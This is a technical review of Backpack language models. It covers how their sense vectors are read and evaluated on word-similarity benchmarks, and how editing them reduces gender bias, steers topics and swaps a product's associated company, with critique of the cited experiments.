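The 350-million-parameter model trained by Skianis and colleagues appears to be the largest Backpack with a published English perplexity. In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) trained larger English Backpacks on OpenWebText. The models' contextualization networks are the size of GPT-2's medium and large versions, which have 345 and 762 million parameters. Each Backpack has 16 sense vectors per token, and the larger one has 36 layers.

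These figures seem to leave out the sense vectors. Cruz and colleagues list their smallest Backpack at 124 million parameters, while Hewitt and colleagues count 170 million for a model with the same layer count, vector length and k. If the largest model uses the 2023 design for its sense network, it would have roughly 890 million parameters in total.

Cruz and colleagues give no English perplexity for any of these models and do not compare the two larger ones with Transformers of equal size. They built the models as starting points for adaptation to other languages, where the larger ones did better. Their work shows that a Backpack of this size can be trained, but not how much worse it predicts text than a Transformer of the same size. The 360-million-parameter model in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* can't show this either, because it was converted from an ordinary Transformer.

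Cruz and colleagues deliberately kept their Backpacks under a billion parameters, and as of late 2026 no one appears to have published a larger one trained from scratch.

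## What do the sense vectors encode?

A Backpack is trained only to predict the next token. Nothing in the training specifies what a sense vector should represent, so researchers have to look for meaning in the vectors afterwards.

### Reading a sense vector

Hewitt and colleagues interpret sense ℓ of a token x by projecting the sense vector onto the vocabulary. They compute EᵀC(x)_ℓ, the sense's fixed list of scores, and look at the tokens with the highest scores.

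For "science", five of the 16 sense vectors give these tokens the highest scores:

| Sense index | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| 3 | fiction, fictional, Fiction, literacy, denial |
| 7 | replication, citation, Hubble, reprodu, Discovery |
| 8 | clones, experiments, mage, experiment, rats |
| 9 | religion, rology, hydra, religions, nec |
| 10 | settled, sett, settle, unsett, Sett |

Sense 3 of "science" favours words that often come straight after it, as in "science fiction" and "science denial". Sense 8 mostly favours words related to laboratories, and sense 10 probably reflects the claim that the science on a question is settled. Sense 9 is harder to describe. It favours "religion", which people often contrast with science, but also "hydra" and "nec", which have no obvious connection to either.

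### Roles that recur across words

The same sense index often does a similar job for different words. Hewitt and colleagues describe four of these roles, with examples like the following:

| Sense index | Role | Word | Some of its highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Relatedness | tasty | culinary, delicious, taste |
| 12 | Relatedness | quickly | quick, quicker, fast |
| 3 | Next word piece | pizza | cutter, tracker, maker |
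| 3 | Next word piece | interest | rate, groups, waiver |
| 14 | Objects of verbs | build | bridges, wall, rapport |
| 14 | Nouns that modify a noun | importance | wellbeing, teamwork, plurality |
| 7 | Associations of proper nouns | Apple | macOS, Siri, iOS |
| 7 | Associations of proper nouns | Messi | Argentina, Barcelona, iesta |

These roles suit a model that predicts text. "Delicious" rarely comes straight after "tasty", but it is more likely than usual in the next few sentences, and sense 12 can raise its probability there. Sense 3 is more useful for predicting the next token. Sense 14 helps complete phrases such as "build bridges" and "the importance of teamwork".

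Hewitt and colleagues wrote the labels after looking at the lists, and they show only three or four words for each index. They don't report how many words in the vocabulary fit each label, or whether other people would have chosen the same labels. The roles also overlap, since sense 12 of "Apple" favours "iPhone" and sense 7 favours other Apple products.

The same sense index can also play different roles for different words. Sense 10 of "science" favours "settled", but sense 10 of many profession words carries a gender stereotype. Sense 7 of "science" favours "replication", although "science" isn't a proper noun. The labels are useful for deciding where to look, but anyone who wants to edit a word still has to check that word's sense vectors.

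### Sense vectors and dictionary senses

A Backpack divides a word by what it helps to predict rather than by its meanings. For example, different sense vectors of "science" help predict "fiction", "experiments" and "settled", although all three can follow the same dictionary sense of the word. Every token has the same number of sense vectors, whether it is a word with many meanings, a word like "the" or a fragment of a word.

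One sense vector can mix several dictionary senses. "Rock" can mean stone or a kind of music, and in a 70-million-parameter Backpack that Skianis and colleagues trained, the two sense vectors most specific to "rock" both blended these meanings. One gave high scores to "punk", "metal" and "shale", and the other to "bedrock", "punk" and "Stones". In their variant with negative weights, one sense vector gave high scores to "canyon" and another to "punk" and "gig".

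Some words in a standard Backpack do have sense vectors that match their dictionary meanings. The same 70-million-parameter model had a finance sense and a river sense for "bank", and it gave the finance sense four times as much weight in a financial sentence as in one about a river. Skianis and colleagues found sense vectors easier to interpret for some words than for others, and they don't claim that a person could label every one.

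*Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* adds sense vectors to an existing model. This produced a clearer division for "article", with one sense vector close to "news" and "newspaper" and another close to "ruling" and "judiciary". The model also had some success using its sense vectors to match words in context to dictionary definitions.

### Why do sense vectors specialise?

Hewitt and colleagues suggest three reasons, none of which they tested directly.

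"Backpack Language Models" argues that a token's sense vectors have to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If one were, the model would in effect have fewer sense vectors, and the paper's experiment varying the number of sense vectors showed that Backpacks with fewer predict text worse. This helps explain why training keeps the vectors different, but not why they would be meaningful to a person, because 16 random lists of 768 numbers would almost certainly be linearly independent too.

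Another possible reason is the feed-forward network that all tokens share. It should give words with similar embeddings similar sense vectors at each index, which could explain why an index keeps its role across words, but not why different indices take on different roles. Training a Backpack with a separate table of sense vectors would be a good test. If the roles no longer lined up across words, the shared network would be the likely cause.

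The third suggestion is that the contextualization network may learn to distribute weight in similar ways for sense vectors with similar roles. For example, if it usually gave most of the weight for index 3 to the token just before the one being predicted, training would adjust every token's sense 3 vector mainly to predict what comes immediately after that token, which is the role Hewitt and colleagues found.

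Chen and Kim provide some informal support for this in *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a student project that Hewitt mentored for a Stanford course. They observed that the 170-million-parameter Backpack often gives a high weight to sense 3 of the immediately preceding token. But this doesn't show whether the pattern of weights produced the role or the other way round. To study the relationship, they suggest training a new contextualization network on frozen sense vectors, or new sense vectors with a frozen network, but they didn't run either experiment.

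Which numbered sense has a given role is arbitrary. In a Backpack with 64 sense vectors per token, Chen and Kim found that sense 44 encoded the gender stereotypes that sense 10 encodes in the 16-sense model.

*Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* adds a penalty to the training loss when a token's sense vectors point along the same line, rather than relying on specialisation to emerge by itself. It uses a single setting for this penalty throughout, so we don't know how much the penalty contributes.

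### Tests of word similarity

Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether words that people consider similar have similar sense vectors, because a few well-chosen lists can make the vectors look more orderly than they are.

They measured similarity with the cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For each sense index ℓ, the similarity of words x and x′ is:

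Sim_ℓ(x, x′) = cos(C(x)_ℓ, C(x′)_ℓ)

They also tried the lowest of the 16 cosines:

Sim_min(x, x′) = min_ℓ Sim_ℓ(x, x′)

With this measure, two words count as similar only if they are similar at every index.

The tests consist of word pairs that people have rated. A method's score is the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the pairs and the ranking given by people's ratings. The score is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

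The four sets of pairs measure different things. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) distinguishes similarity from association. A cup is similar to a mug but only associated with coffee. For this dataset, 500 native English speakers rated 999 pairs of nouns, verbs or adjectives for similarity alone. *SimVerb-3500* (Gerz, Vulić and colleagues, 2016) applied the same guidelines to 3,500 verb pairs. On a scale from 0 to 10, "reply" and "respond" scored 9.79, "snore" and "snooze" 4.15, and "stay" and "leave" 0.17.

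The other two sets are older and smaller. WordSim-353 has 353 pairs, and its instructions didn't clearly separate similarity from association. Raters gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10, higher than "car" and "train". RG-65 dates from 1965 and has 65 pairs. Hewitt and colleagues class it as a test of relatedness, but Hill and colleagues consider it a test of similarity.

| Method | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
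|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, minimum over senses | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| Transformer (124M), embeddings | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| GPT-2 (1.5B), embeddings | 0.523 | 0.418 | 0.670 | 0.706 |
| GPT-J (6B), embeddings | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
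| Specialised, one vector per word | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.835 | 0.764 |
| Specialised, several vectors per word | 0.605 | 0.528 | not given | 0.807 |

Sense 12 did better on all four sets than the embeddings of the 124-million-parameter Transformer trained on the same text, which supports the "relatedness" label. Of the Backpack's measures, sense 14 did best on verbs and worst on RG-65, which also fits its label. If sense 14 of a verb encodes its likely objects, then "cook" and "bake" should have similar vectors because people cook and bake many of the same things.

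Taking the minimum worked best on SimLex-999 but much less well on WordSim-353. A likely reason is that pairs like "coffee" and "cup" are close at some indices and far apart at others. Taking the minimum would then give them a low similarity score, which would improve the result on SimLex-999 but worsen it on WordSim-353.

Sense 12 scored higher than the embeddings of GPT-J, a Transformer with 6 billion parameters, on three of the four sets. GPT-J's embeddings scored 0.012 higher on RG-65, a negligible margin with only 65 pairs. This result is less impressive than the difference in size suggests, because the test used only GPT-J's embeddings and a large Transformer does most of its computation in later layers. The embeddings of the smaller GPT-2 also beat GPT-J's on three of the four sets, so these scores are a poor measure of how much a model has learned about words. Researchers have obtained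 better word vectors by distilling them from the representations a Transformer computes for words in context.

The specialised methods also did better than the Backpack. The method that uses several vectors per word scored higher than every Backpack measure on the three sets for which Hewitt and colleagues give its score. Gerz and colleagues had already listed even higher scores, 0.74 on SimLex-999 and 0.63 on SimVerb-3500, for vectors refined with a database of paraphrases and hand-made linguistic constraints. They also found that individual raters' scores on SimVerb-3500 correlated with the mean of the other raters' scores at 0.86 on average, far above the 0.502 of sense 14.

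The Backpack had an advantage in these tests because similarity could be measured with any of its 16 sense vectors or with the minimum across them, while each Transformer had a single embedding per token. Picking the best of these measures after seeing the scores would overstate the Backpack's performance. Still, sense 12 did well on all four sets, which is unlikely to be luck.

Skianis and colleagues later tested the Backpack that Hewitt and colleagues released and found the same pattern, which makes luck an even less likely explanation. The minimum was again best on SimLex-999, with a correlation of 0.568, and a single sense was best on RG-65 and WordSim-353. Their scores were 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the original scores, which they attribute to differences in vocabulary coverage and to choosing the best sense separately for each set.

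They also compared the sense vectors in their 70-million-parameter Backpack with the same model's embeddings. On WordSim-353, the best sense had a correlation of 0.70, and the embeddings had 0.45. Averaging the cosines of all 16 senses gave 0.67, so most of the advantage didn't depend on picking the best sense.

This also means that similarity is spread across several sense indices. Six of the 16 senses in that model had correlations above 0.6. With 64 senses per token, only eight exceeded 0.6 in a standard Backpack, compared with 37 in the variant with negative weights. The average cosine between a word's sense vectors was only 0.14, so these 37 weren't near-copies of each other.

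### What a list of top tokens leaves out

The five highest-scoring tokens are about 0.01% of the vocabulary, and a large negative score can matter as much as a large positive one. All the extreme scores that Hewitt and colleagues report for sense 10 of "developer" are negative, including −15.3 for "She" and −15.1 for "herself". Someone who looked only at the highest scores could easily miss the stereotype.

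Chen and Kim found grammatical information in the negative scores of common function words. The ten lowest-scoring tokens for sense 5 of "the" include "were", "have", "remain" and "admit", all forms that go with plural subjects. This sense vector lowers their logits, which makes singular verbs relatively more likely. The lowest-scoring tokens for sense 9 of "and" include past-tense verbs such as "consulted", "danced" and "nodded".

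Chen and Kim also plotted all the scores for several sense vectors. For content words such as "sports" and "man", the scores formed a bell curve. For "and" and "the", some sense vectors had lopsided distributions or several peaks. When they marked 50 plural nouns on the plots for "and", the nouns bunched together. These sense vectors seem to raise or lower a whole grammatical class at once, so the five highest-scoring tokens summarize them poorly.

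Word fragments can also be hard to interpret. Some are easy to guess from the rest of the list. For example, "reprodu" begins "reproduce", and "iesta" in the list for "Messi" probably ends the name of his teammate Iniesta. Others, such as "iol" in the list for "pizza", are obscure. A fragment's own sense vectors are even harder to interpret, because the same fragment can appear in many unrelated words. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult even in English and may be harder in languages whose words have more internal structure.

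### Why one word rather than another?

Often the useful question is narrower than what a sense vector encodes in general. Someone may want to know which sense vectors made the model prefer "she" to "he" in a particular sentence. Chen and Kim answer this with what they call a contrastive saliency score. For sense ℓ of the token at position j, it is:

α_ℓij × (score for the target − score for the foil)

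The target is the word whose probability we want to explain, and the foil is the word we compare it with. Both scores come from the list EᵀC(x_j)_ℓ. In the invented example of "the nurse", the contrastive score of sense 1 of "nurse" is 0.75 × (2 − (−1)) = 2.25, and the other three sense vectors have contrastive scores of zero. The contrastive scores over the whole prefix add up to the difference between the two logits.

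Subtracting the foil's score removes whatever raises both words' scores equally. Chen and Kim tried the method on "The nurse came into the room. When", with "she" as the target and "he" as the foil. Contributions to "she" alone tended to highlight "When", presumably because any pronoun is likely after it, while the contrastive scores highlighted "nurse".

The results for verbs were less intuitive. In "the authors laugh and smile", "smile" is correct rather than "smiles" because "authors" is plural. But the largest contrastive scores belonged to the sense vectors of "the", especially sense 5, which lowers the scores of plural verbs. Its weight can't be negative, so it can never favour "smile" over "smiles". The contextualization network can only give it more weight after a singular subject and less after a plural one. Chen and Kim found that the average weights for singular and plural sentences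 of this type differed mainly at sense 5 of "the". When they scaled this sense vector up, the model chose singular verbs more often, as expected from its scores.

They then swapped the weights between matching sentences, so that the model combined the sense vectors of "the author laughs and" with the weights from "the authors laugh and". In all 20 sentences of this type, the model switched to the plural verb. The opposite swap produced a singular verb in 13 of 20. In simpler sentences such as "the author laughs", the swaps changed the verb in only 7 and 1 of 20 cases. Chen and Kim add that the model may tend to predict plural verbs in general, which could explain part of the difference between the two directions. Even so, some of the information about number clearly reaches the prediction through the weights on the noun's neighbours rather than through the noun's own sense vectors.

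Chen and Kim also used contrastive scores to look for dictionary senses. For a target such as "black", they took 500 Wikipedia sentences containing the word and used 1,000 common tokens as foils. They then grouped the foils according to which parts of the context favoured "black" over them. At sense index 0, "white" was grouped with "American", "German" and "European", which suggests race or nationality. At index 1, it was grouped with words including "Red" and "short", which suggests appearance. When they grouped the sense vectors themselves, "white" appeared only with "black" and the capitalised forms of both words, at both indices. In this example, the distinction a dictionary would make was visible only in how the model used the sense vectors in context. The division was imperfect, since the group at index 0 also contained "been", "mother" and "director".

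## Can editing sense vectors by hand change what the model says?

Once people know what a sense vector encodes, they can try to change the model by rescaling or rewriting that vector. Hewitt and colleagues tried this in 2023 on their 170-million-parameter Backpack. They weakened the sense vectors that carry a gender stereotype, strengthened those related to a chosen topic, and rewrote those that link a product to its maker. They measured a clear effect from the gender and topic edits, but published only a few text samples for the product edit.

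In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt (2024) later described these evaluations as proofs of concept. He added that there was still room for a more rigorous test of how precisely such edits change a model.

### Weakening a gender stereotype

While reading lists of scores, Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession words favours pronouns that fit the profession's gender stereotype. It raises the logit of "She" after "nurse" and lowers it after "developer". The lists also reflect more than gender, with "corruption" and "HR" also near the bottom for "developer".

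The edit multiplies sense 10 of the profession word by a number below 1. Sense 10 of "nurse" gives "he" a score of −11.4, so if that sense has a weight of 0.1 in some sentence, deleting the sense raises the logit of "he" by 1.14. That makes "he" about three times as likely relative to any word whose score from the sense is zero.

To measure the effect on bias, Hewitt and colleagues took 40 profession nouns from WinoBias, an existing dataset for studying gender bias. They put each noun into 13 prompts, such as "My CEO said that", "I really liked my CEO. In fact," and "The CEO was with the car. When". Each prompt mentions one profession and stops where "he", "she" or "they" could come next. For each prefix x, they computed

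max( p(he | x) / p(she | x), p(she | x) / p(he | x) )

and averaged the results. Taking the larger of the two ratios means that a preference for "she" after "nurse" can't cancel a preference for "he" after "CEO". A model with no preference would score 1, and a model that always made one of the pronouns three times as likely as the other would score 3.

One version of the edit deleted sense 10 of every profession noun. The other removed only a fraction of it, fitted separately for each noun on five different prompts, such as "The nurse came into the room. When".

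For comparison, they edited their 124-million-parameter Transformer with a method based on one that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016 for older word vectors. They subtracted the embedding of "she" from the embedding of "he" and treated the difference as the direction of gender. They then removed the part of each profession noun's embedding that lay along this direction, again trying both full removal and removal of a fitted fraction.

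| Model and edit | Average ratio | Reported reduction in bias |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 | |
| Transformer, gender direction removed | 6.72 | 5% |
| Transformer, fitted fraction removed | 7.02 | 0% |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 | |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack, fitted fraction of sense 10 removed | 2.16 | 65% |

The percentages measure the reduction in the ratio's excess over 1, which is an unbiased model's score. Measuring from 1 is reasonable because the ratio can't go any lower. The unedited Backpack exceeded 1 by 3.34, and deleting sense 10 removed 1.46 of that, or 44 per cent, while the ratio itself fell by 34 per cent. The fitted fractions reduced the excess by 65 per cent and the ratio by 50 per cent. After this best edit, one pronoun was still on average more than twice as likely as the other.

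Removing part of a biased sense vector works better than removing all of it, probably because full removal overcorrects for some nouns. If the other sense vectors in the prefix lean slightly towards "she" and sense 10 of the profession noun leans strongly towards "he", removing part of sense 10 can balance them, but removing all of it makes "she" more likely. Sense 10 could also counteract the bias for a few nouns, so deleting it would increase their bias. Hewitt and colleagues don't report the fitted fractions, which would help distinguish these cases.

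The edit also slightly raised the probability of "they" relative to "he" and "she".

### How much does the bias result show?

The unedited Backpack was much less biased than the unedited Transformer, and Hewitt and colleagues say they have no strong hypothesis as to why. The unedited Backpack also did better than the edited Transformer, so only part of the gap between the final scores of 2.16 and 6.72 comes from the edit.

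Some of the initial difference could be due to chance, since Hewitt and colleagues trained each model only once. The metric makes this more likely, because a few extreme sentences can greatly raise an average of ratios. For example, nine sentences with a ratio of 2 and one with a ratio of 50 average 6.8. A median, or an average of the logarithms, would show whether the Transformer is more biased in general or only in a few sentences.

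The Transformer edit is also a weak baseline. It estimates the gender direction from a single pair of words and changes only the embedding, so the twelve non-linear layers that follow can still produce the association from what remains. The fitted version did worse than full removal. Either removing almost nothing worked best on the five fitting prompts, or the improvement on those prompts didn't carry over to the others. The experiment shows that this embedding edit fails, but it doesn't show that Transformers are hard to debias. Retraining a few of the Transformer's parameters on balanced examples would have been a stronger baseline. Hewitt's thesis later tests ordinary finetuning alongside a method that selects and trains sense vectors automatically.

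The two edits also differ in that people found sense 10 by searching a trained Backpack for vectors that encoded the stereotype, whereas the Transformer edit used a direction chosen in advance. Making such a search possible is partly the point of a Backpack, but it means that the result depends on the editor's search as well as the architecture. Chen and Kim suggest making the search more systematic by adding up their contrastive scores for "she" against "he" over many pairs of sentences, which would rank the sense vectors without anyone reading the lists.

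The test is narrow. No prompt names the person or reveals their gender, so the test doesn't check whether an edited model still prefers "she" for a CEO called Mary. Deleting sense 10 of "CEO" doesn't change the sense vectors of "Mary", which suggests that it would, but Hewitt and colleagues didn't measure this. Hewitt later added sentences that already use a pronoun for the person, to check that an edited model stays consistent. He also set a stricter standard, counting a sentence as a success only if the two probabilities are within a factor of 1.5.

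The list of nouns is also flawed because it includes "construction", presumably from "construction worker". This produces prefixes such as "My construction said that", where neither pronoun is natural, so these sentences add noise to the average.

More seriously, the metric measures only the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she", so a model that gave each word a probability of one in a million would get a perfect score. Deleting sense 10 of "nurse" also lowers the logit of "professional", and the test can't detect such side effects. Hewitt and colleagues don't report the edited model's perplexity, which would reveal any general damage. In the later *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues correct this by strictly limiting how far an edited model may deviate from the original.

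Even with these weaknesses, the main result is hard to dismiss. Changing one of the 16 vectors for each noun removed almost half of the excess bias across a range of sentence structures. The fractions fitted on one set of prompts also worked on another, as we would expect if the bias sits in a fixed vector. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* also reports tracing a gender bias to the senses of specific characters and reducing it, so the approach isn't limited to English words.

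### Steering text towards a topic

The gender edit changes one sense vector of one word at a time. To make a Backpack write about a topic, Hewitt and colleagues instead strengthened a large share of all the sense vectors in the model. An editor supplies a few topic words, such as "arts" and "culture", and the method scores every sense vector by how strongly it favours them:

s = bᵀEᵀC(x)_ℓ / max(EᵀC(x)_ℓ)

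Here b is a list with a 1 for each topic word and a 0 for every other token, so the numerator is the sum of the sense vector's scores for the topic words. The denominator is its highest score for any token. Dividing by the highest score prevents a sense vector from ranking near the top merely because all its scores are large. If "music" is the only topic word, the fraction reaches its maximum of 1 when "music" is the sense vector's top token.

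The method then ranks all 804,112 sense vectors by this score and gives each one a multiplier, δ, according to its place in the ranking. Hewitt and colleagues tested three strengths:

| Place in the ranking | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Next 15% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Next 20% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Bottom 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the model writes, it multiplies each contextualization weight by the sense vector's δ:

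o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij δ_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

At the highest strength, 40 per cent of the model's sense vectors, more than 320,000, start with a multiplier of at least 3. Most of them can have only a slight connection to a topic like "sports", so the edit is imprecise.

If the multipliers stayed high, the model would keep pushing the topic long after establishing it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore reduce them as the topic appears, a process they call annealing. For each sense vector of each word in the text, they add up the positive scores that the vector gives to the words written so far. Call this total a. A large total means that the text already contains words that the sense vector favours, so there is less reason to boost it. They convert the total into a number g, and use g to mix the original multiplier with 1:

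g = σ(6 − f × a) × (1 + j) / 100

new δ = g × δ + (1 − g)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, j is the position of the word in the text, and f is 7.5 divided by the largest multiplier in use. (The last equation in the paper has 1 − a instead of 1 − g, but the description in words requires 1 − g.) At strength 3, f is about 2.3. If none of the words so far have a positive score, σ is 0.998 and barely reduces the boost. If the sense vector gives even one word in the text a score of 5, σ falls below 0.01 and almost no boost remains. The factor (1 + j)/100 separately reduces the boost to about a tenth of its full size for the tenth word and about half for the fiftieth, so the sense vectors of more recent words get a larger boost.

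Unlike the gender edit, this edit depends on context, because annealing changes a sense vector's multiplier as the text grows. The multiplier is always positive, so the sense vector still pushes predictions in its usual direction.

### The comparison with PPLM

Hewitt and colleagues compared their method with Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), which Dathathri and colleagues introduced in 2019. They applied PPLM to their Small Transformer. PPLM steers an ordinary Transformer without retraining it. As the model writes, PPLM uses gradients, which are also used in training, to find a change to the model's internal vectors that would make the topic words more likely, then moves the vectors in that direction by a chosen step size. Hewitt and colleagues describe PPLM as considerably slower than their method, which needs no gradients.

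The topics were the 17 categories of a tweet classifier built by Antypas and colleagues, and the topic words came from the category names. The model generated 500 texts per topic at each strength. A text counted as on topic if the classifier gave the intended category a probability above 0.5.

A model could do well on this test by repeating "sports" over and over, so Hewitt and colleagues also measured quality with MAUVE, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a collection of generated texts matches a collection of human ones. The score falls if the generated texts are unnatural or too alike. They pooled the generated texts from all topics and compared them with held-out web pages. They also counted how many of the generated tokens were topic words.

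| Model and setting | Texts on topic (%) | Topic words among tokens (%) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| PPLM, step size 0.01 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| PPLM, step size 0.04 | 23.9 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| PPLM, step size 0.05 | 30.3 | 5.5 | 0.62 |
| PPLM, step size 0.06 | 37.7 | 12.3 | 0.41 |
| PPLM, step size 0.07 | 40.8 | 18.8 | 0.25 |
| Backpack, unedited | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.92 |
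| Backpack, strength 1 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| Backpack, strength 2 | 24.3 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strength 3 | 35.3 | 3.5 | 0.83 |

PPLM reached the highest accuracy, but its text deteriorated much faster as control increased. At strength 3, the Backpack wrote on topic 35.3 per cent of the time, with a MAUVE score of 0.83. At a step size of 0.06, PPLM did slightly better, at 37.7 per cent, but its MAUVE score was 0.41. About one in eight of PPLM's tokens was a topic word, compared with one in 29 of the Backpack's.

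A possible reason is that strengthening a sense vector makes a set of related words more likely together, since a vector that favours "music" probably also favours "band" and "album". Hewitt and colleagues designed the method with this in mind. The share of topic words is consistent with this explanation. When both methods had about 24 per cent accuracy, the Backpack used little more than half as many topic words as PPLM.

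The unedited Backpack had a slightly lower MAUVE score than the unedited Transformer, 0.92 against 0.95, so the Backpack's advantage at higher strengths doesn't come from writing better text without edits. But the comparison changes both the model and the method. Running PPLM on the Backpack would have separated their effects. The paper also doesn't test the simpler method of adding a fixed amount to the logits of the topic words and leaving the sense vectors unchanged. If that worked about as well, the sense vectors would be contributing little.

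Neither method controls the topic reliably. Even at the strongest Backpack setting, almost two thirds of the texts missed their topic, according to the classifier. The classifier may be wrong about some of these, because it was meant for tweets and the models generate text resembling web pages.

### When the text breaks down

For 15 of the 17 topics, Hewitt and colleagues printed the first sample from the Backpack at strength 2 that the classifier accepted. The accepted sample for fashion introduces an article about a fashion label, moves on to "fashion week" and "fashion style", and then repeats "fashion" almost continuously to the end. The average MAUVE score at this strength was 0.90, so a large collection of texts can score well even when some of them are useless.

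The samples for other topics were mostly more varied, although not always coherent. The food sample opens with food trucks and ends with a shooting. PPLM also produced repetitive text. Its gaming sample repeats "gaming" several times near the end, and its pop culture sample keeps inserting "pop" where it makes no sense.

Annealing should have prevented the fashion loop, since each "fashion" in the text reduces the boost to the sense vectors that favour the word. Hewitt and colleagues don't explain why it failed. Small language models often keep repeating themselves once they start, so the loop may have continued after the boost had gone.

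Chen and Kim identified another way the multipliers may have contributed. Multiplying sense vectors by numbers above 1 shifts the logits towards the topic and also makes them larger overall, which concentrates probability on the leading word. If three words have logits of 3, 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 67 per cent. Doubling all three logits raises that to 87 per cent without changing the words' ranking. Chen and Kim point out that as a sense vector's multiplier grows without limit, the model ends up giving all the probability to one token, rather than reflecting all of the sense vector's scores.

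They corrected this by dividing the weighted sum by the root mean square of the multipliers:

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij δ_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ / √( (1/nk) Σ_j Σ_ℓ δ_ℓij² )

Only differences between the multipliers now matter. If every multiplier were 3, for example, the denominator would also be 3, and the model would behave as if nobody had edited it.

With this correction, accuracy at the three strengths rose from 12.1 to 13.9 per cent, from 24.3 to 30.8 per cent and from 35.3 to 42.8 per cent. The last figure is higher than any PPLM reached. But the models also used more topic words, 4.8 per cent instead of 3.5 per cent at the highest strength. Chen and Kim didn't calculate MAUVE scores because of technical problems and a lack of time.

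Much of the improvement may come from stronger control. At strength 2, the corrected method produced text with 2.4 per cent topic words and was accurate 30.8 per cent of the time. A straight line between the original method's results at strengths 2 and 3 gives an accuracy of about 29 per cent for the same share of topic words, so the correction seems to help only slightly for a given amount of repetition. We would need the MAUVE scores to know whether it improves the text.

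### Replacing Apple with HP

Hewitt and colleagues also tried to change what a Backpack associates with a name. Their main example makes "MacBook" evoke HP, a rival computer maker, instead of Apple. Scaling a sense vector can't do this because it changes the strength of all the vector's associations at once, so the edit has to change the vector's direction.

Let c be one of the sense vectors of "MacBook", r the embedding of "Apple", the word to remove, and a the embedding of "HP", the word to add. The score that the sense vector gives "Apple" is c · r. To bring this score to zero while changing c as little as possible, we subtract some multiple t of r:

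(c − t r) · r = c · r − t ‖r‖² = 0

Solving the equation gives t = (c · r)/‖r‖², where ‖r‖² is the squared length of r, or r · r. The resulting vector, c − tr, is the projection of c onto the null space of r, the set of all vectors that give "Apple" a score of zero.

The next step is to give "HP" the score that "Apple" has lost. Adding a multiple u of a to the sense vector raises the score of "HP" by u‖a‖². For this to equal c · r, u must be (c · r)/‖a‖². The edited sense vector is therefore

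c̃ = c − (c · r / ‖r‖²) r + (c · r / ‖a‖²) a

Suppose that r and a are orthogonal, meaning that r · a = 0. The new scores are then

c̃ · r = 0

c̃ · a = c · a + c · r

The edit adds the score that "Apple" lost to the score "HP" already had. If a sense vector of "MacBook" gave "Apple" a score of 8 and "HP" a score of 1, it would now give them 0 and 9. The contextualization weight stays the same, so in any sentence "HP" would gain exactly as much from this sense vector as "Apple" lost.

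In practice, the embeddings of two computer companies are unlikely to be orthogonal, because words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. Adding a restores some of the score for "Apple", and subtracting r removes some of the score for "HP". If the two embeddings have the same length and a cosine of 0.4, "Apple" keeps 40 per cent of its original score and "HP" gains only 60 per cent of that score, so the new scores in the example above would be 3.2 and 5.8. The replacement is exact for unrelated words but weaker for similar ones, which people are most likely to want to swap.

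The edit applies this rule to all 16 sense vectors of "MacBook", so the editor doesn't have to find the right one. A sense vector with a high score for "Apple" changes a lot, and one with a score near zero hardly changes. Other words change too. The score of any word w changes by

(c · r) × (a · w / ‖a‖² − r · w / ‖r‖²)

When c · r is positive, the edit tends to raise the scores of words whose embeddings resemble that of "HP" and lower the scores of words whose embeddings resemble that of "Apple". If the edit works, it can therefore shift a group of associations, perhaps including "iPhone", rather than just one company name.

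### A problem with the printed formula

The formula that Hewitt and colleagues printed isn't quite the one derived above. In the same notation, it is

c̃ = c + (c · r / ‖C(x_r)_ℓ‖²) × (a/φ − r), with φ = ‖a‖² / ‖r‖²

where x_r is "Apple". The denominator is the squared length of a sense vector of "Apple", while the projection they describe in words requires the squared length of its embedding, ‖r‖². With ‖r‖² in that place, the formula matches the derivation exactly, including the role of φ. The printed version appears again in Hewitt's thesis.

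With the printed denominator and orthogonal embeddings, the edit moves a fraction ρ = ‖r‖² / ‖C(x_r)_ℓ‖² of the score from "Apple" to "HP". This fraction is 1 only if the sense vector and the embedding r have the same length. If the sense vector is twice as long as the embedding, the edit moves a quarter of the score. If it is half as long, the edit moves four times the score, and a sense vector that gave "Apple" 8 would now give it −24. The fraction would also vary between sense indices for reasons unrelated to "MacBook". The printed denominator may be only a slip of notation, and the published samples don't show which formula produced them. Anyone repeating the experiment should use ‖r‖² as the denominator.

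### What the samples show

The evidence consists of two short texts from this edit and one from a similar edit. In the first, the MacBook is famous for its shape and size, but HP has kept to a strategy of building computers around Linux; the text then describes an invented HP product from 2014. In the second, the MacBook first appears in 2000, and HP follows with a flood of laptops. The similar edit moved the American football player Tom Brady from the Patriots to the Colts. Given "I was thinking about Brady's role on", the model continued with "the Colts".

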